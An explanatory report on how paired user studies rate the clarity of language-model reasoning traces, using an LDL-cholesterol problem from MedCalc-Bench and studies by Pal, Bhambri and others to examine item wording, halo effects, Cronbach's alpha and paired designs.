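# Rating the clarity of model-written reasoning: what paired user studies ask, how they are tested, and what they show

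## Reasoning traces and the study used as the main example

Many recent language models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some researchers ask people to score how clear traces are, then use the scores to compare models or ways of producing traces. A small example problem helps show what these scores measure.

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a set of medical calculation problems for testing language models, includes the case of a 37-year-old man with swollen feet and a puffy face. His total cholesterol is 215 mg/dL, his HDL cholesterol is 10 and his triglycerides are 385. The task is to calculate his LDL cholesterol. Here are two invented traces for this problem, one orderly and one rambling.

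> LDL cholesterol equals total cholesterol, minus HDL cholesterol, minus one fifth of the triglycerides. The patient's total cholesterol is 215, his HDL is 10 and his triglycerides are 385, all in mg/dL. One fifth of 385 is 77. Therefore LDL = 215 − 10 − 77 = 142 mg/dL.

> Need LDL. Haptoglobin is 64, no use here. Total is 215. Take off HDL and triglycerides over 5, or is it over 2.2? No, 2.2 is for mmol/L and these are mg/dL, so 5. 385 over 5 is 75, wait, 77. HDL of 10 looks very low but that's what the note has. 215 less 77 is 138, less 10 is 128. So 128.

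The first trace is more clearly written, and most readers would probably say so, but its last line is wrong. The correct result of the subtraction is 128. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, made a similar mistake on the same problem. It recalled the right formula and picked out the right three values, but wrote 142.

A preference for the first trace would show that readers found it better laid out. It would not show whether they had checked the subtraction, whether they could now work out the next patient's LDL, or how the model arrived at 142.

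### What a trace is and why people read it

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a reasoning trace before its final answer. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of text that earned a reward.

GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights anyone can download, is a typical case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format with separate channels for the trace and the answer that users see. Users can set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and higher settings produce longer traces on average. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's traces averaged more than 20,000 tokens per problem.

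Training a model to reason may have little to do with making its reasoning clear. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained another such model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on mathematics problems, and *DAPO* (2025) gives the reward in full. The model earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and −1 if it did not, with an added penalty once its text ran past 16,384 tokens. No term in that reward depends on whether a person can follow the working, so any clarity in the traces must come from somewhere else, presumably in large part from the human writing in the model's earlier training.

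People still read traces, for different purposes. Some want to check an answer. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had a model recompute the reference answers of MedCalc-Bench and had physicians work some of the same cases. Where the model and the physicians disagreed, the researchers read the model's traces to look for a scoring rule it had misapplied throughout. Other readers want to learn a method, as a student does, or as a scientist might when a model reaches a result that no human has. Still others read traces to oversee the model, watching for signs that it relies on something it should not. A trace could serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so it helps to distinguish three properties.

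Correctness is whether the answer or a given step is right. MedCalc-Bench counts a laboratory value as right if it falls within 5% of the reference answer, so in this example 128 passes and 142 fails.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes in its definition that a plausible trace looks coherent and logical whether or not its reasoning is valid.

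Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

The orderly trace above is plausible but incorrect. Readers cannot tell from the text whether it is faithful, because a model might have reached 142 by a route that the trace leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example that makes the gap between plausibility and faithfulness easy to see. Suppose that engineers add a second component to a model and train it on human-written explanations to produce text justifying the model's decisions. The text may convince everyone who reads it, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the model decided.

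Rating studies collect evidence through rating items, each a single question or statement that a person scores on a fixed scale, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7 (survey researchers call this a Likert item). For instance, a rater might give "the steps were clear" a 4. The score records a reader's judgement, so it most directly measures plausibility. Linking it to correctness or faithfulness requires separate evidence.

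### How Pal, Bau and Singh set up their study

*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) mainly tests whether a trace from one model leads other models to the same answer. It also includes a small user study, which tests whether the traces that did this well also pleased human readers. The user study is the main example here because it is small enough to describe completely and its design raises most of the difficulties that larger rating studies face.

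The researchers took 10 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which covers 55 calculators that doctors commonly use. Each problem pairs a patient note, often several paragraphs long, with a request for one value or score. A model has to recall the formula or scoring rule, find the patient's values in the note and do the arithmetic. Recall matters most. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) put the calculator's specification into the prompt, and one mid-range model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. He concludes that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can remember formulas and do exact arithmetic, tasks that clinicians leave to a calculator.

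For each problem, the researchers produced four traces, each from a different source. Two sources are single models, GPT-OSS-20B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which always choose the most probable next token. The other two are ensembles, in which several models build one trace together. The ensembles also use QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Trace source | Writes the sentences | Chooses among them |
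|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B | no other model |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | no other model |
| QwQ+DAPO/OSS | QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| QwQ+OSS/DAPO | QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-20B | DAPO-Qwen-32B |

An ensemble writes a trace one sentence at a time. The writing models (the generators) read the problem and the trace so far, then propose candidates for the next sentence, each at most 15 tokens long. The choosing model (the evaluator) computes the perplexity of each candidate, which measures how poorly that model predicts the text. If the evaluator gives the N tokens of a candidate the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ). The perplexity is 2 if every token has probability 1/2, and 10 if every token has probability 1/10. The candidate with the lowest perplexity becomes the next sentence of the trace, and the process repeats until a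 generator signals the end of its reasoning or the trace reaches a maximum length.

This rule picks the sentence that the evaluator rates as most likely and doesn't check whether it is true, so it may pick a wrong sum in a familiar format. The result might still read smoothly, because the rule would tend to favor conventional phrasing over odd turns and digressions such as "wait, 77".

Fifteen computer science or healthcare researchers took part in an anonymous online survey. Each saw five examples, drawn at random and balanced across the four sources. Participants rated the traces on three five-point items: clarity of steps, ease of following, and confidence that they had understood (felt understanding, in this report's terms). They also ranked the sources from most to least understandable. The survey collected no demographic information, so the healthcare researchers' ratings can't be compared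 with the computer scientists'.

### The result, and two warnings that came with it

The raters scored the DAPO-Qwen-32B traces and the QwQ+DAPO/OSS ensemble above the other two sources on all three items, and also ranked them higher. The gaps are large for a five-point scale. On clarity of steps, the ensemble's mean score was 1.58 points higher than GPT-OSS-20B's, and DAPO-Qwen-32B's was 1.16 points higher. The two leading sources were only 0.41 points apart on the same item, and the paper's significance tests give conflicting results on whether that gap is more than chance.

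Pal and colleagues asked participants to rate reasoning traces instead of testing what participants could do with them. They acknowledge this as a limitation, and explain in a footnote that MedCalc-Bench requires medical expertise that their participants often lacked.

The explanation is reasonable, but it also gives a reason to doubt the ratings. Khandekar and colleagues sorted the benchmark errors of several models by type. When GPT-4 worked without a solved example, 57% of its errors came from not knowing the right formula or rule, 30% from taking the wrong values from the note, and 13% from arithmetic. A careful layperson can catch the bad subtraction in the LDL example but has no way of knowing whether to divide the triglycerides by 5 or by 6. Raters who can't detect this second kind of error, which was the most common, can still give the reasoning a 5 for clarity.

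The need for expertise might also have been partly avoidable. The researchers could have given participants the formula, as Krohn-Grimberghe did with his models, and asked them to find the faulty step. Participants would still have needed some medical knowledge to read the patient note, for example to recognize that a blood pressure of 160/100 counts as hypertension.

On the 100 benchmark problems that Pal and colleagues used for their main experiments, GPT-OSS-20B got 43% right with its own traces and DAPO-Qwen-32B got 41%. If the ten problems in the user study were typical, most of the traces the raters read led to answers marked wrong. The answer key was itself unreliable. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the benchmark's original test answers are wrong or impossible to compute from the note. These errors affect any comparison of the clarity ratings with accuracy, but not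 the ratings themselves.

Accuracy near 40% is also far below what current systems reach. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, report 86.73% on a corrected version of the benchmark, using one model to write calculator code and another to extract the values from the note. The percentages come from different versions of the test, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, the readers rated reasoning from fairly weak models, and stronger ones may write quite differently.

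The other warning comes from Pal and colleagues, who ask for caution in reading their user study because it includes only four combinations of models. This matters most for their claim that readers prefer traces which bring other models into agreement, which rests on comparing those four combinations. Four combinations can be ranked in 24 ways, so a measure unrelated to clarity would still have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the raters' order exactly.

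With only four sources, it is also hard to tell what the raters were reacting to. GPT-OSS-20B wrote one of the two lower-rated sources by itself and was a generator for the other, but it wrote no part of the two higher-rated ones. The whole pattern could therefore come from readers disliking how GPT-OSS-20B writes, with the ensemble method contributing little.

The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B at low effort because it scored best on MedCalc-Bench at that setting, but low effort also gives the shortest traces. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, lists medium as the default. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased answers, found that the larger GPT-OSS-120B averaged 24 tokens of reasoning at low effort, with a median of zero. A medical calculation presumably takes more reasoning than a question about social stereotypes, and the smaller model may behave differently. But if the GPT-OSS-20B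 traces were terse, low clarity scores would be expected. Including the same model at medium effort as a fifth source would have helped to show whether terseness was the cause.

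## What the questions about clarity, following, confidence and preference ask

Pal and colleagues call their four criteria Clarity of Steps, Ease of Following, Confidence and Best Overall. These names don't always match the sentences that raters responded to, and the scores measure only the responses to those sentences.

Clarity of Steps has the best match. Raters judged whether "the reasoning steps were clear and well explained", from 1 (very unclear) to 5 (very clear). But a step can be clear without being explained. Anyone who can divide will find "385 / 5 = 77" clear, but it doesn't explain why the triglycerides should be divided by 5. A rater who notices this has to decide whether to rate clarity or explanation, and a score of 3 doesn't show which they chose.

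The Ease of Following item reads, "The answer follows clearly from the reasoning steps." This statement is about logic, so a reader could find a page of algebra exhausting and still agree with it. The scale is also mislabelled. It runs from 1, "very difficult", to 5, "very confident", but the statement needs labels like "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". A rater who sees at once that the answer does not follow could give a 5, meaning "very confident", to a trace that deserves a 1. "Very confident" is also the top label of the Confidence item, so its use here may be a copying error in the paper that never appeared in the survey. Even with the right labels, the score would be a poor guide to how easy a trace was to read.

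For their main experiments, Pal and colleagues had another model delete any sentence of a trace that stated the answer. They don't specify whether the raters read the full traces or the shortened ones. Raters given a shortened trace would have needed to see the answer elsewhere to judge whether it followed.

The Confidence item is "After reading, I feel confident I understood the reasoning." It concerns the rater's own understanding, so a kidney specialist and a programmer could give the same trace a 5 and a 2 and both be reporting accurately. It doesn't measure confidence in the answer, since a reader can be sure they understood an argument and also sure that it is wrong. Only a test of understanding can show whether raters who feel they understood the reasoning actually did.

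For Best Overall, participants were asked to rank the explanations "from most understandable to least understandable", although the name suggests a general preference and Pal and colleagues summarize their finding in terms of "user preference ratings". Someone could find one trace the easiest to understand and still prefer another for checking a patient's cholesterol, for example because it states its formula. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* has annotators rank explanations by "overall quality", which is broader but leaves each annotator to decide what quality means. In any ranking, one trace must come first, even if all four are unreadable.

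### Four traces that should get different scores

Writing traces that are good in one respect and bad in another is one way to test what the items can detect. The four traces below concern the patient from the opening example, whose LDL is 128.

This trace has clear steps but starts from a wrong formula (it should divide by 5):

> LDL cholesterol equals total cholesterol, minus HDL cholesterol, minus one sixth of the triglycerides. One sixth of 385 is about 64. Subtracting 10 and 64 from 215 gives an LDL of 141 mg/dL.

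In the next, every step is right, but the answer doesn't follow from them:

> LDL cholesterol equals total cholesterol, minus HDL cholesterol, minus one fifth of the triglycerides. 215 minus 10 is 205. One fifth of 385 is 77, and 205 minus 77 is 128. The LDL is 205 mg/dL.

Here is one that is correct but terse:

> 215 − 10 − 77 = 128.

And one that is correct but full of detours:

> LDL is total cholesterol minus HDL minus a fifth of the triglycerides. The swelling may point to the kidneys, but it doesn't change the formula. Total minus HDL is 215 − 10 = 205. That is non-HDL cholesterol, and the question is about LDL, so I also subtract a fifth of the triglycerides, 385 / 5 = 77, to get 128. Adding back gives 128 + 77 + 10 = 215, which matches the total.

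If raters take the wording literally, their scores should look roughly like this:

| Trace | Steps clear and well explained | Answer follows | Confident I understood | Rank by understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | high | high | high | near the top |
| Answer doesn't follow | high | low | uncertain | uncertain |
| Terse | clear, but not explained | high if the reader knows the formula | depends on the reader | probably low |
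| Detours | middling | high | middling to high | probably low |

The trace with the wrong formula scores highest. The items don't cover whether the premises are true, so they give raters no reason to mark it down. A doctor who notices the "one sixth" would probably lower some scores anyway, being understandably reluctant to praise a wrong answer, and those scores would then reflect correctness, which the items don't mention. Lay raters wouldn't lower their scores for this reason, because they can't tell that the formula is wrong.

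The trace that ends in 205 should lose points on exactly one item. Raters have a fair chance of noticing the mismatch because 128 and 205 appear almost next to each other, but they would be less likely to notice it in a trace of several thousand words. The orderly trace from the opening example, which gives 215 − 10 − 77 as 142, is harder to score because its answer agrees with its last step, but that step is wrong. Two careful raters could disagree about whether that answer "follows", and the item includes no guidance for this case.

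This trace could get different ratings depending on whether raters go by the item's sentence or its name. A rater who goes by the sentence gives it a 5, because the answer does follow from the reasoning. If the survey also displayed the name "Ease of Following", another rater with the same opinion of the trace might give it a 2, because the detours make it hard to follow.

### The halo effect

In Pal and colleagues' study, the results for the four criteria hardly diverge. The table shows each source's lead over GPT-OSS-20B, in scale points for the three rating items and in rank positions for the ranking.

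| Trace source | Clarity of Steps | Ease of Following | Confidence | Best Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ+DAPO/OSS | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| QwQ+OSS/DAPO | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The four sources are in the same order in every column. Any two criteria correlate at 0.98 or above across the sources, but two sources score well above the other two, so almost any two measures that agreed on that split would correlate strongly.

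The leading sources may really have been better in every respect. The items may also be too alike for raters to tell apart. Or the raters may have formed a general impression of each trace and given it roughly the same score throughout, which psychologists call the halo effect. Edward Thorndike, who coined the term, found in a study published in 1920 that people rating others tended to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior, and let that feeling influence their judgement of each quality. A tidy first sentence might similarly raise a trace's scores on every item, and an early "wait, 77" could lower its score for logic. Average scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so requires separate scores for each trace, and traces that are good in some respects and poor in others, like the four above.

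There is some evidence that raters can distinguish certain qualities of a text. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, had 425 people rate machine-written German summaries on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as simple and complicated. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. "Logical", "coherent", "complete" and "precise" formed one group, and "simple" and "straightforward" formed another. So these raters distinguished how difficult a text was from how well it was put together, but drew little distinction between its logic and its completeness.

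This is encouraging for an item about ease of reading, but less so for one meant to separate "well explained" from "the answer follows". The parallel is not close, though, because Pham and colleagues told participants to ignore content as far as they could, so "logical" probably meant that the summary sounded logical. They also dropped adjective pairs that belonged to more than one group, which makes the remaining groups look more distinct than they were in the raters' judgements.

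Language models that score text have a similar weakness, and the method used to measure it could also be applied to people. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) started with texts that people had already scored on several qualities. For each quality, they separated the texts where its score was in line with the other scores from those where it wasn't, such as a fluent summary that gets its facts wrong. They then checked how well the model's scores agreed with the human scores in each group. Agreement should be about equal if the model judges the quality separately, but worse in the second group if a general impression of the text affects its score.

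The study tested three models on whether news summaries agreed with their source articles. When a model analyzed the whole summary and then scored it, the correlation with human scores differed between the two halves by 0.12 to 0.22. When the method broke the summary into small claims and checked each against the article, the difference fell to 0.05 or 0.06 and was not statistically significant. Narrow questions seem to leave less room for a halo, and I see no obvious reason why that would hold only for machines. The method treats human scores as the truth, so it can't detect a halo in them.

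### What Cronbach's alpha leaves open

Researchers who use several items often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the items go together (their internal consistency). *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives its standardized form:

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Here k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. Three items with an average correlation of 0.7 have an alpha of 2.1 / 2.4, or about 0.88. Researchers commonly accept an alpha above 0.70.

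Pal and colleagues don't report alpha, but a larger study of the same kind probably would. A high value is easy to misread, because it doesn't show that the items measure different things. If each rater gave a trace the same score on every item, the average correlation between items would be 1 and so would alpha, yet the researchers would have learned no more than they would from a single item. A strong halo effect therefore produces a very high alpha.

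A high alpha also doesn't show that the items all measure one thing. For example, a questionnaire might have six items, three about ease of reading and three about correctness, where items on the same topic correlate at 0.8 and items on different topics don't correlate at all. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 are on the same topic, so the average correlation is 6 × 0.8 / 15 = 0.32. Alpha is then 1.92 / 2.6, or 0.74, which passes the usual threshold even though the two topics are unrelated. With five items on each topic, alpha rises to 0.85. In the simulations in *Development of a Microsoft Excel tool for applying a factor retention criterion*, alpha was also mostly above 0.80, however weakly the underlying dimensions were related.

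*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* states that internal consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a scale to measure a single trait. Published studies still get this wrong. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes one that took alpha values of 0.90 to 0.92 as evidence that its scale "is measuring one construct".

Factor analysis can help with both questions, but neither statistic can show that a scale measures the right thing. Ratings of "The text was pleasant to read", "The text was well written" and "I liked the style" would probably correlate strongly, and a study could report a high alpha for them under the heading "quality of reasoning".

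### A longer questionnaire: the study by Bhambri and colleagues

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (August 2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati ask whether the traces that are best for training a model are also the ones people find understandable. They used nine items, where Pal and colleagues used four.

The problems come from CoTemp QA, a set of questions about events that overlap in time. A typical problem gives dated facts about a person, followed by a question such as which position the politician Gilbert Collard held while he was a member of the European Parliament. The researchers compared four kinds of trace. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model known for its long traces, wrote the originals. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, turned these into summaries of under 100 words and into explanations written after the fact. A program produced the fourth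 kind, the "correct" traces, by filling in a template with the type of time relation and the relevant fact.

The researchers trained four small models on each kind of trace. The R1 traces led to the most accurate answers for all except Qwen3-8B. The program's correct traces were among the worst training material.

For the user study, they recruited 25 people per kind of trace through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. This was a between-groups design, so each person saw only one kind. Everyone read the same five questions, each with the model's answer and a trace, and after each one marked six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end they answered three questions about workload, where a low score is better. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, which reports the same user study, give the complete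 scores:

| Item, in brief | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability: could anticipate next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Comprehensibility: understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Comprehensibility: followed each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Interpretability: understood why the model concluded as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
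| "Faithfulness": no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| "Faithfulness": consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The R1 traces did worst on every item but still scored above the midpoint of 3 on all six statements. Their readers found them tiring and frustrating, yet on the whole mildly agreed that they could follow them.

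The researchers compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every rater in one group with every rater in another. U is the number of pairs in which the rater from one chosen group gave the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Two groups of 25 make 625 pairs, so U should be near 312.5 if the groups don't differ. When R1 traces were compared with correct traces on predictability, U was 176.5, so one group scored higher in about 28% of pairs and the other in about 72%, with ties split evenly. The paper reports significant differences between R1 and each of the other kinds of trace on every measure except mental demand, where R1 differed significantly only from the correct traces.

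These test results need some caution because the August paper contains several errors. It gives the number of participants as 100 in one place and 125 in another. It calls the scores medians, but 3.46 is almost certainly a mean, because the median of whole-number ratings is either a whole number or halfway between two. For the comparison of frustration ratings between R1 and correct traces, U is 176.5 in the text and 102.5 in the table. Another U is given as 102.2, which is impossible because U must be a multiple of 0.5. The gaps between R1 and the rest are around a point, large enough that the ordering is probably right despite these errors, but the exact p-values deserve little weight.

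The two items under "faithfulness" do not measure faithfulness in the technical sense, which concerns the process that produced the model's answer. One asks whether there were "major gaps or missing reasoning steps", and the other whether the reasoning agrees with "the facts or evidence provided in the context". These are sensible questions about completeness and fit with the source text. The interpretability item comes closer to faithfulness, since it asks whether the trace helped the reader understand why the model reached its conclusion. But readers see only the trace, so they can report only whether it seemed to explain the conclusion.

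The scores within each column barely vary. For the explanations, all six statements fall between 4.26 and 4.29. The item about gaps makes a halo effect look likely. The correct trace for the Collard question gives only the time relation, "during", and the fact to use, that Collard was general secretary from November 30, 2018 to 2022. It doesn't give the date he entered the European Parliament or rule out any other position. The R1 trace gives the date, goes through the other positions and gives a reason for choosing general secretary over party member. Yet the correct traces scored 4.72 for having no major gaps and the R1 traces 3.33. Readers may have felt that such an easy question needed only the relevant fact, but it seems at least as likely that they were rewarding a short, tidy text.

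The workload items are somewhat independent of the six statements. The correct traces scored best on all six, but their readers reported more effort than readers of the summaries or the explanations. The template might well add to the effort because it leaves readers to compare the dates themselves.

### Writing items that can come apart

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) separate these judgements better in *ReTrace*. They showed 18 people traces either as plain text or in one of two interactive visualizations. Participants judged whether the model's answer was correct, then rated their confidence in that judgement and the logical soundness of the reasoning. They rated ease and workload separately, and completed tasks that tested their comprehension.

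The underlying reasoning was the same in every format, so changing the format should affect ratings on a good ease item but not on a good soundness item. With a timeline visualization, the median for ease rose from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, and the median for soundness remained at 4 out of 5. The other visualization raised both medians by one point, so the separation wasn't perfect, but it was much clearer than in either of the two studies above.

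Definitions also help. The thesis on varied explanations defines each criterion for annotators and describes what low, middling and high scores look like. For coverage, a low score means the explanation misses the most critical points, a middling score means it gives a reason but not the main one, and a high score means it includes the most important reasons. However, the score bands overlap (a 3 is both "very bad" and "OK"), and the non-redundancy criterion also covers whether the explanation accords with common sense, which is a separate issue.

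A set of items for rating traces could look like this:

| What it measures | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of steps | I could tell what each step was doing. | 1 strongly disagree to 5 strongly agree |
| Explanation | Where a step needed a reason, the trace gave one. | 1 strongly disagree to 5 strongly agree |
| Ease of following | How easy was the trace to read from beginning to end? | 1 very hard to 5 very easy |
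| Support for the answer | If every step is right, must the answer be right? | yes, no, can't tell |
| Correctness | Is any formula, value or calculation wrong? | yes (mark it), no, can't tell |
| Felt understanding | I am confident that I understood the reasoning. | 1 strongly disagree to 5 strongly agree |
| Overall preference | Which trace would you rather have for checking this answer? | choose one, or no preference |

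The "can't tell" option matters most for lay raters, who would otherwise have to guess about the formula. Asking raters to mark the faulty line gives the researchers an answer they can check. The preference item names a purpose because a student learning the method might reasonably choose a different trace from a doctor in a hurry.

Before the main study, researchers could try the items on constructed traces like the four above. The trace that ends in 205 should score low on support for the answer and high on clarity of steps. If it scores low on both, either the wording needs more work or the raters are scoring a general impression. If most raters answer "no" to the correctness item for the trace that divides by 6, the researchers should supply the formula or find raters who know it.

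## What makes two ratings a pair

Suppose one rater gives the orderly LDL trace from the opening example a 5 for clarity and the rambling one a 4, while another gives them a 3 and a 2. The raters disagree about how clear the traces are, but both rate the orderly one a point higher. Subtracting each rater's score for the rambling trace from their score for the orderly one leaves only that one-point difference, on which they agree.

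In the strict sense, two ratings are a pair if the same rater gave them, on the same item, to traces from two different sources for the same problem. Researchers also use looser pairings. One rater may score source A on one problem and source B on another, or two raters may score different sources' traces for the same problem. In the between-groups study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, for example, the ratings shared problems but not raters.

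Subtracting one rating in a strict pair from the other removes three kinds of variation. Some raters are more generous than others, some problems are harder and make any trace look less clear, and some raters know particular problems well, as a kidney specialist knows kidney function. Subtraction removes only the differences in generosity if the two ratings share just the rater, and only the differences in difficulty if they share just the problem.

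### How much precision pairing adds

Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings for each source, and ρ the correlation between the two ratings in a pair. The variance of the difference is then

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If ratings have a standard deviation of σ = 1 and the two ratings in a pair have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) = 0.8. With 15 raters each contributing one pair, the standard error of the average difference is √(0.8/15), or 0.23. If two separate groups of 15 people give the ratings instead, ρ is 0 and the standard error is √(2/15), or 0.37. Reducing it to 0.23 without pairing would take 38 people per source, or 76 in all.

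The looser pairings fall in between. Suppose the rater's generosity accounts for 0.3 of the variance, the problem's difficulty for 0.2, and the match between rater and problem for 0.1. The remaining 0.4 comes from the traces themselves and from chance.

| Arrangement | ρ | Standard error, 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same problem | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Same rater, different problems | 0.3 | 0.31 |
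| Different raters, same problem | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Different raters, different problems | 0 | 0.37 |

These figures assume that no rater or problem appears in more than one pair. Most studies break this assumption, and a later section deals with the consequences.

Pairing does not reduce the standard error if ρ is 0, which would happen if all raters were equally generous and all problems equally hard. If ρ is negative, pairing increases the standard error. This could happen if half the raters love terse traces and hate long ones, and the other half feel the opposite way, because anyone who gives one trace a high score then gives the other a low score. With ρ = −0.3, the standard error rises to 0.42, which is higher than with separate groups. Pairing also cannot remove a bias that all raters share, such as a liking for bullet points.

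Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured the benefit on real data. They had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations from English into German and Chinese. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and calculated how likely a repeat study was to preserve every ranking that the original had found significant. In the German data, giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled this probability compared with no grouping. Having each rater score every system, but on different documents, helped too, but generally less. In the Chinese data, rescaling each rater's scores to the same mean and spread could make up the difference, but the researchers still strongly recommend grouping by document from the start.

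Pal and colleagues may not have collected strict pairs. Each participant saw five "examples", which could mean five problems with four traces each or just five traces. The ranking question suggests the former, because participants could only rank traces they had seen. Such vague descriptions are common. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarization systems and found that only 26 fully described which raters judged which texts.

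The ambiguity matters because Pal and colleagues analyzed their ratings in two ways. Their main text uses independent t-tests, which treat the ratings of two sources as coming from separate groups, and an appendix uses paired tests. The 0.41-point gap in clarity of steps between the two leading sources was significant only in the paired tests, as one would expect if the paired ratings were positively correlated. But the independent tests also included a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes significance harder to reach, and the paired tests used far more observations than there were raters.

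### Scores, preferences, choices and rankings

Raters can score each trace separately or compare traces directly. Only separate scores show how good the traces are. Scores of 5 and 4 describe two clear traces and scores of 2 and 1 describe two poor ones, but a direct comparison would give the same result in both cases. Separate scoring is also the usual method. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales. But these scales are coarse, so a rater who thinks both traces are good and one is slightly better may give both a 4.

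A graded preference can capture that difference. The rater sees two traces side by side and marks a scale that runs from "A is much better" through "no preference" to "B is much better". The answer is already a paired difference, so there are no separate ratings to subtract. With four sources, though, there are six pairs, and each needs a separate judgement.

In a forced choice, the rater has to pick trace A or trace B. This is quick, but it hides indifference. If 60% of raters choose A, perhaps all of them prefer it, or perhaps only 20% of raters prefer it and the other 80% see no difference and split evenly. Allowing a "no preference" answer distinguishes these cases.

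A full ranking of four traces settles all six comparisons between them but doesn't record how much clearer one trace is than the next. In best–worst scaling, a less demanding variant, raters pick only the best and the worst trace. This settles five of the six comparisons, all but the one between the middle two.

Steen and Markert compared scoring with ranking, using 100 news articles with five summaries each. People either scored the summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked them without ties. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For coherence, agreement was 0.22 with scores and 0.43 with rankings. For repetition, it was 0.27 with scores and 0.18 with rankings. Most of the summaries contained little repetition, so people who had to rank them were probably choosing an order almost arbitrarily. Ranking traces for ease could fail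 in the same way if most traces in a study are easy to follow.

Other evidence mostly favors comparison when the aim is to rank texts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers from the same pool either scored these against a detailed list of criteria or chose the better of two. Choices recovered the intended order much better (average rank correlation 0.91, against 0.15 for scores) and took less than half the time. The advantage per judgement was smaller: 67% of choices favored the better document, compared with 54% of score comparisons. A long list of legal criteria is also quite different from one question about clarity.

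*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a similar test with experts judging paintings. In 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and quality, the experts agreed more when comparing two paintings than when scoring one at a time. The gain was largest for overall merit, the vaguest of the qualities. "Clear and well explained" is fairly vague too, so comparison might also help raters agree on it.

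The drawback is that each trace's rating then depends on the trace shown beside it. A middling trace looks worse next to an excellent one and better next to a poor one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The effect can also occur when traces are scored separately, because raters remember the traces they have just read. Only a between-groups design avoids the problem entirely. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studies language models as judges, warns that comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style, and that preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

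*Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that language models judging translations were better at ranking them for accuracy and fluency when they saw two together. They were no better at locating errors, because they flagged fewer false errors but missed more real ones. If people behave the same way, researchers who want raters to find the faulty step should show them one trace at a time.

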